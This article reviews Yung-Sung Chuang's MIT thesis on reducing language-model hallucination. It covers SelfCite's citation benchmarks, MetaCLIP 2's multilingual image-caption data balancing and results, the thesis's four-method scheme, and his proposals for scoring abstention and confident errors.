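| System | Average F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with an example in the prompt | 65.6 | 220 |
| ContextCite, 256 calls | 68.9 | 100.8 |
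| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| LongCite-8B, trained with an entailment reward | 75.0 | 105.9 |
| SelfCite, best of ten | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| SelfCite, trained | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| SelfCite, trained, then best of ten | 79.1 | 94.7 |
| Claude Citations | 81.3 | 88.8 |

The row for the entailment reward is the most informative comparison because it used the same starting model and training procedure as SelfCite and changed only the reward. SelfCite's reward scored 2.9 points higher. ContextCite, an earlier method that SelfCite's second author, Benjamin Cohen-Wang, developed with others, also removes parts of the source, but it removes random parts many times to estimate how much each sentence matters.

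Training kept most of the benefit while adding little time. The trained model took 26.2 seconds per example, compared with 24.3 for LongCite-8B, while best-of-ten took 149.0 seconds for sampling and 34.0 for ranking. The answers were about as accurate as before training, scoring 69.8 compared with 69.6.

The team tested Anthropic's Citations API, released in January 2025, with an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The API did not split Chinese text properly and cited about 800 tokens at a time, so the team first divided the Chinese documents into sentences. Claude's lead over the best SelfCite result came from one dataset, DuReader, where Claude scored 93.2 and SelfCite 80.3. On the other four datasets, SelfCite averaged 78.8 and Claude 78.3. SelfCite's result is good for a model with 8 billion parameters, though the comparison is with a 2024 model.

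SelfCite's main results relied on external supervision, although its reward did not and the thesis lists the method as needing none. Those results started from LongCite-8B, which had already been trained to cite on 45,000 examples produced with commercial models. The team also tried a version without those examples, starting instead from 11,000 that ContextCite had generated. SelfCite training raised that version's F1 from 65.7 to 71.5, still below the 73.8 that LongCite-8B scored before any SelfCite training.

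### What the citations can and cannot establish

SelfCite rewards citations that influenced the model, while a reader wants citations that prove the statement. Chuang acknowledges the difference and says that the two goals overlap, as the benchmark results suggest. A citation can meet one goal but not the other when the model can produce part of the answer without the documents. Buchmann and Gurevych give the example of a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the DR Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. A reader needs both. But a model that can identify the capital without the first document may assign the date the same probability when that document is removed, and SelfCite would then give little reward for citing it.

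Such questions remain hard for newer models. Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models and counted only correct answers, so that wrong answers would not be mistaken for citation errors. On questions that chain together two to four facts, even GPT-5.2 cited only 87.0% of the necessary documents. They did not test SelfCite in that comparison, but they class it among methods that take more computation because they need several passes through the model. That is true of best-of-ten selection, but the trained model answers in one pass.

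SelfCite also improved results on ALCE, a benchmark that requires citations to whole passages instead of sentences. Training raised recall from 62.3% to 71.7% and precision from 57.0% to 62.1% on its ASQA questions. A newer method, *C²-Cite* (2026), reports 74.4% and 76.3% on ASQA, but the two studies may differ in their set-up, which can make scores very hard to compare. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) gives LongCite-8B a recall of only 23.6% and a precision of 27.1% on ALCE. These figures are so far from the thesis's figures for the same model that the two probably measured different things.

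SelfCite needs access to a model's output probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. It also does not check whether the source is accurate, so a citation to a false sentence can receive a high reward if that sentence led the model to its statement. Unlike Lookback Lens, however, SelfCite still shows readers where a claim came from, so they can judge the source themselves.

Chuang also gave talks on related problems during his doctoral years. Underline, which hosts conference presentations, lists long contexts, passage reranking and watermarks for detecting AI-generated text among his topics. In his thesis he thanks Cohen-Wang, Nour Jedidi, Linlu Qiu and others at MIT for their collaboration.

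## Meta internships, the doctoral thesis and the position since, 2024 to 2026

DoLa, Lookback Lens and SelfCite all start from a trained model, so none of them can supply a fact missing from the training data. Chuang's fourth thesis project, MetaCLIP 2, changes the training data, though with pictures and captions instead of text alone. He worked on it as an intern at FAIR, according to his GitHub profile (voidism).

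In his thesis, Chuang thanks Hu Xu, Shang-Wen Li, Yang Li, Dong Wang and Bernie Huang for working closely with him on MetaCLIP 2. He also thanks Luke Zettlemoyer, Michihiro Yasunaga and four others for his most recent Meta internship, in which he explored visual reasoning. He gives no dates for either, but the MetaCLIP 2 work must have begun before the paper came out in July 2025, and the visual reasoning internship before he submitted the thesis that December. None of the thesis's four main chapters comes from the visual reasoning work.

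### How MetaCLIP 2 chooses its training data

OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, is an image-text model. One network turns a picture into a vector and another does the same for a caption. Training pulls each picture's vector towards that of its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions in the batch, much as SimCSE does with sentences. For picture *i* the loss is

−log [exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ)],

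where s(i, j) is the similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*, and τ controls how heavily close rivals count. The trained model can sort pictures into categories without further training by comparing each picture with a phrase for every category. Many multimodal language models also use CLIP's image network to process pictures.

A few concepts, such as cats and cars, appear millions of times in pictures on the web, while a landmark such as Taipei 101 is rare. The English version of MetaCLIP, which Hu Xu and others published in 2024, used a list of 500,000 concepts to balance them, but it discarded every caption that was not in English.

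In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) extended the method to the rest of the web:

1. **List the concepts in each language.** The lists come from WordNet, a database of word meanings, in 31 languages, and from Wikipedia in 329. They contain single words, two-word phrases and page titles.
2. **Match captions to concepts.** Software identifies a caption's language and searches the caption for entries from that language's list. The lists stay separate because the same letters can mean different things: "mit" is German for "with". Captions that match nothing drop out.
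3. **Set a threshold *t* for each language.** Sort the concepts from rarest to most common and add up their matches until they reach 6% of the total. The number of matches for the concept at that point is the threshold.
4. **Thin out the common concepts.** A concept with *n* matches gets the sampling probability min(1, t/n). A picture stays in if the sampling picks at least one concept in its caption.

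The English threshold, *t*, was 170,000. If 17 million English captions mentioned a cat, each would have a 1% chance of being kept because of that match. A caption that also mentioned a concept with only 5,000 matches would always be kept, so the number of cat captions kept could exceed *t*.

In a language with much less data, few concepts would reach the English threshold of 170,000 matches, so the common ones would be left almost untouched. In tests on a small model, giving each language its own threshold raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into categories, from 61.1% to 64.7%. The exact share of rare concepts mattered much less, and Chuang reports no consistent difference between 3%, 6% and 10%.

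Choosing the two-word phrases also took some work. The usual measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance, so it gives very high scores to typing errors that occur only once. The team replaced it with

score = (count + 1)^0.7 × (PMI − PMI₃₀),

where PMI₃₀ is the 30th percentile for that language. The top five phrases were then "United States", "of the", "New York", "such as" and "has been". Three of these describe nothing that a picture could show, so the lists are cruder than the word "concept" suggests.

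The paper calls the approach a "no-filter philosophy" because the requirement for English was the last filter left in the original pipeline. However, the thesis also describes filtering with a safety classifier, which removed sexual and violent material, and a face detector, which helped remove personal information.

Chuang and colleagues' conference slides give the size of the finished dataset as 5 billion pairs, about 2 billion of them English. The project's web page, Meta FAIR's *Meta CLIP 2* (2025), gives a total of 2.5 billion. The larger figure is more plausible because, according to the paper, English pairs made up 44% of the data and were about as numerous as the 2.5 billion pairs in the earlier English dataset.

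### Why other languages had hurt English

Earlier multilingual models usually did worse in English than their English-only counterparts, a problem researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Chuang and colleagues traced it to two causes.

One was the training budget. If English is 44% of the data and the number of training pairs stays the same, the model trains on less than half as much English as before. So the team made each batch 2.3 times as large (about 1/0.44) and kept the number of training steps the same. This raised the total from 13 billion pairs to 29 billion, counting repeats.

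The other was the size of the model. Even with the larger budget, ViT-L/14, the largest image network in OpenAI's CLIP, scored lower on ImageNet after worldwide training (78.8%) than after English-only training (79.5%). The bigger ViT-H/14 improved from 80.4% with English-only training to 81.3% with worldwide training. It also needed the larger budget, because worldwide training on 13 billion pairs gave only 79.5%.

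Chuang looked for a reason by comparing the gradients from English examples with those from 35 other languages. A gradient is the direction in which training examples push a model's weights, and a cosine similarity of 1 between two gradients would mean that both push the same way. At the end of training, the average similarity was 0.546 in the smaller network and 0.697 in the larger one, which fits the idea that languages compete more for space in a small model. He compared only two networks, however, and presents this as a possible explanation.

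Adding other languages to the same amount of English clearly improved the larger network's performance in English, but more training on English might have helped just as much. The worldwide model saw 2.3 times as many pairs as the English-only model, and the team did not train an English-only model on the same number of pairs, 29 billion.

### Benchmark scores and their limits

MetaCLIP 2 was compared mainly with mSigLIP and SigLIP 2, two Google models trained on private data. Babel-ImageNet translates the ImageNet categories into 280 languages. XM3600 tests whether a model can find the right caption for a picture in 36 languages, and CVQA has multiple-choice questions about pictures from different cultures, asked here in local languages. All the MetaCLIP 2 models in the table use ViT-H/14.

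| Model | Pairs seen | ImageNet | Babel-ImageNet | XM3600 | CVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mSigLIP, larger version | 40bn | 80.6 | 46.4 | 62.8 | 49.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | 40bn | 83.2 | 40.8 | 59.7 | 49.0 |
| MetaCLIP 2, English only | 13bn | 80.4 | – | – | – |
| MetaCLIP 2, no English | 17bn | 71.4 | 49.9 | 59.9 | 56.8 |
| MetaCLIP 2, worldwide | 29bn | 81.3 | 50.2 | 64.3 | 57.4 |

MetaCLIP 2 used 28% fewer training pairs than the Google models. (The "72% fewer" on Meta FAIR's page should read "72% as many".) SigLIP 2 was still better on ImageNet. The paper's claim that MetaCLIP 2 outperforms all previous multilingual systems is too strong, because on XTD-10, another multilingual test, mSigLIP found the right caption 88.8% of the time, compared with 87.5% for MetaCLIP 2.

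The largest gain on the cultural tests was in recognising landmarks from around the world. The English-only model scored 52.8% on the Google Landmarks Dataset, and the full worldwide model scored 69.0%. Chuang cites this 16-point gain as evidence that poor data selection, not a shortage of data, caused the gap. With equal training budgets of 13 billion pairs, the worldwide model scored 65.8%, and this fairer comparison still supports him. Accuracy hardly changed on the other tests. It rose from 37.2% to 37.9% on Dollar Street, which has pictures of household objects from homes at different income levels, and stayed at 93.4% on GeoDE, which has pictures of objects from different regions.

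Two CVQA examples in the thesis help separate culture from language, since both questions are in English. The first question is what climate a traffic light is for, and the image shows a type that some Japanese regions use to stop snow building up. The English-only model chose "hot region" and the worldwide model chose "snowy region". The second example shows a mountain nyala, an Ethiopian antelope, and the English-only model identified it as a buffalo.

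The model's accuracy still varies widely by language. On XM3600, it found the right caption 83.6% of the time in German and 62.2% in English, but only 16.6% in Swahili, 6.5% in Cusco Quechua and 1.2% in Māori. The ten languages with the most training data averaged 75.6%, and the others averaged 59.9%.

Chuang also acknowledges problems with the tests. Most established benchmarks draw on North American and Western European material and focus on English. XM3600's pictures were chosen by location, but from a collection that may favour Western scenes and tourism. GeoDE relies on crowdworkers, whose backgrounds and care are hard to check. He considers CVQA relatively unbiased, and MetaCLIP 2 had one of its clearest leads on it. He expects better benchmarks to reveal more benefits from worldwide data, but this has not yet been shown.

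### Chuang's share of the work

Chuang is the first of 16 authors, 12 of whom were at Meta. The first author is normally the person who did the most, and according to voidism, he worked on pre-training the model. But the basic method of listing, matching and balancing came from the earlier MetaCLIP, which Hu Xu had led. Xu and Shang-Wen Li are the new paper's corresponding authors. In his acknowledgments Chuang says the project taught him a great deal about large-scale training and data curation. It seems fair to credit him with leading the research on this extension, within a programme that others had started. The paper appeared in the main track of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025.

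### The thesis and its four methods

Chuang submitted the thesis *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models* on 12 December 2025, and MIT dates the degree February 2026. The readers were Yoon Kim, a co-author of several of the papers, and Jacob Andreas, who was also Chuang's academic adviser. The US Air Force's Artificial Intelligence Accelerator paid for part of the work.

The thesis assigns two methods to each of its two kinds of hallucination:

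| Hallucination | Method | When it acts | What guides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | MetaCLIP 2 | Pre-training | Concept lists |
| Parametric | DoLa | Decoding | Differences between layers |
| Contextual | SelfCite | Fine-tuning | The model's own probabilities |
| Contextual | Lookback Lens | Decoding | Labelled examples |

MetaCLIP 2 fits this scheme only loosely. Chuang includes it because, he argues, no later correction can recover knowledge a model never learned, and English-only filtering makes well-documented things rare in the training data. He chose an image-text model as a test case because training one takes days or weeks instead of months, and because a mismatch between a picture and a caption is easier to see than a factual error in text.

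Those are sensible reasons for an experiment, but CLIP only ranks the options it receives. It doesn't write text, and it cannot decline to answer. Its choice of "buffalo" shows a gap in knowledge, but not whether the same gap would make a language model state something false. For that step, Chuang relies on other researchers' evidence that language models answer questions better when their training data contains more documents on the subject. He did not train a language model on text balanced in this way.

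MetaCLIP 2 includes a test that connects its image network to a language model. On CVQA questions in English, the combined system scored 46.0% with the English-only image network and 67.5% with the worldwide one. Scores on several other tests barely changed. The CVQA gain is good evidence that training pictures affect what a multimodal system can answer, though the tests measure accuracy and not how often the system makes things up.

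The abstract for Chuang's thesis defence omits MetaCLIP 2 and pairs the other three methods with three kinds of knowledge: parametric, contextual and attribution. A defence usually comes before the final submission, so he may have settled on the two-by-two scheme late. The earlier division arguably suits SelfCite better, because SelfCite mainly shows readers the evidence for an answer, which is useful even when the answer contains no hallucination.

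### His published views

Chuang thinks hallucination is dangerous mainly because it is hard to notice. Ordinary software tends to fail with an error message or a crash, whereas a language model states false things as fluently as true ones, so people have to stay alert while using a tool meant to save them effort. He mentions lawyers whom courts have sanctioned for citing cases that a model invented, and a study of medical content in which GPT-4 hallucinated 28.6% of the time and GPT-3.5 39.6%. Those models are now several generations old, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems.

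He proposes three changes to how developers build and test models. The first is to stop teaching new facts during fine-tuning. He cites work by Gekhman and colleagues, who found that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly in fine-tuning and, after learning them, hallucinate more about facts they had learned before. Chuang takes this to mean that such training teaches a model to make confident statements without the knowledge to support them. He would use retrieval for new facts and a separate stage of large-scale "mid-training" for whole new domains.

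His second proposal is to stop rewarding guesses. When a test counts only correct answers, a model can score higher by guessing than by saying "I don't know". Chuang suggests giving no points for abstaining and deducting one for a confident error. If a correct answer earns one point, a model that is right with probability *p* can expect p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points from answering, so it should answer only when *p* is above one half. He also recommends the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between a model's stated confidence *c* and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The expected penalty, p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², is lowest when c = p, so a model does best by reporting its real confidence.

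DoLa's results on LLaMA-33B are an interesting case for this proposal because DoLa raised the score largely by reducing how often the model declined to comment. If an informative true answer earns one point, an uninformative true answer earns none and a false answer loses one, DoLa raises the total from −5.8 to 5.5 per hundred questions. Ordinary decoding scores higher only if the penalty for a false answer is nearly three points or more, which might be reasonable in medicine.

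The third proposal is to learn from corrections by users who care about a subject, such as a researcher correcting a chatbot on their own field. Chuang says that in annotation projects he managed, paid workers often passed the job to ChatGPT instead of reading the documents. He acknowledges that a system would have to separate real corrections from casual chat, and experts from people who are unsure. This may be the hardest of the three proposals to implement, since users also "correct" answers that were right, and training on those exchanges could teach a model to abandon correct answers.

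Chuang's closing remarks make fairly clear what he means by "trustworthy", though he does not define it formally. He writes that solving hard maths problems shows a model's upper bound, while its usefulness in practice depends on its lower bound, which includes its worst behaviour, its rare errors and how confident it is when wrong. He says such systems "remain toys rather than tools" as long as there is a real chance that they will confidently state falsehoods. This standard is stricter than the one his own experiments apply, since they mostly report average scores, which can improve even if the worst errors remain.

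These views concern training and testing models. In the thesis's conclusion, Chuang calls reliability a "shared responsibility" but takes no position on regulation or wider questions of AI governance.

### Position since the degree

No reliable public source names an employer or post for Chuang after his doctorate in February 2026. His MIT CSAIL profile, last updated in October 2024, still lists him as a graduate student, and voidism still describes him as a final-year PhD student.
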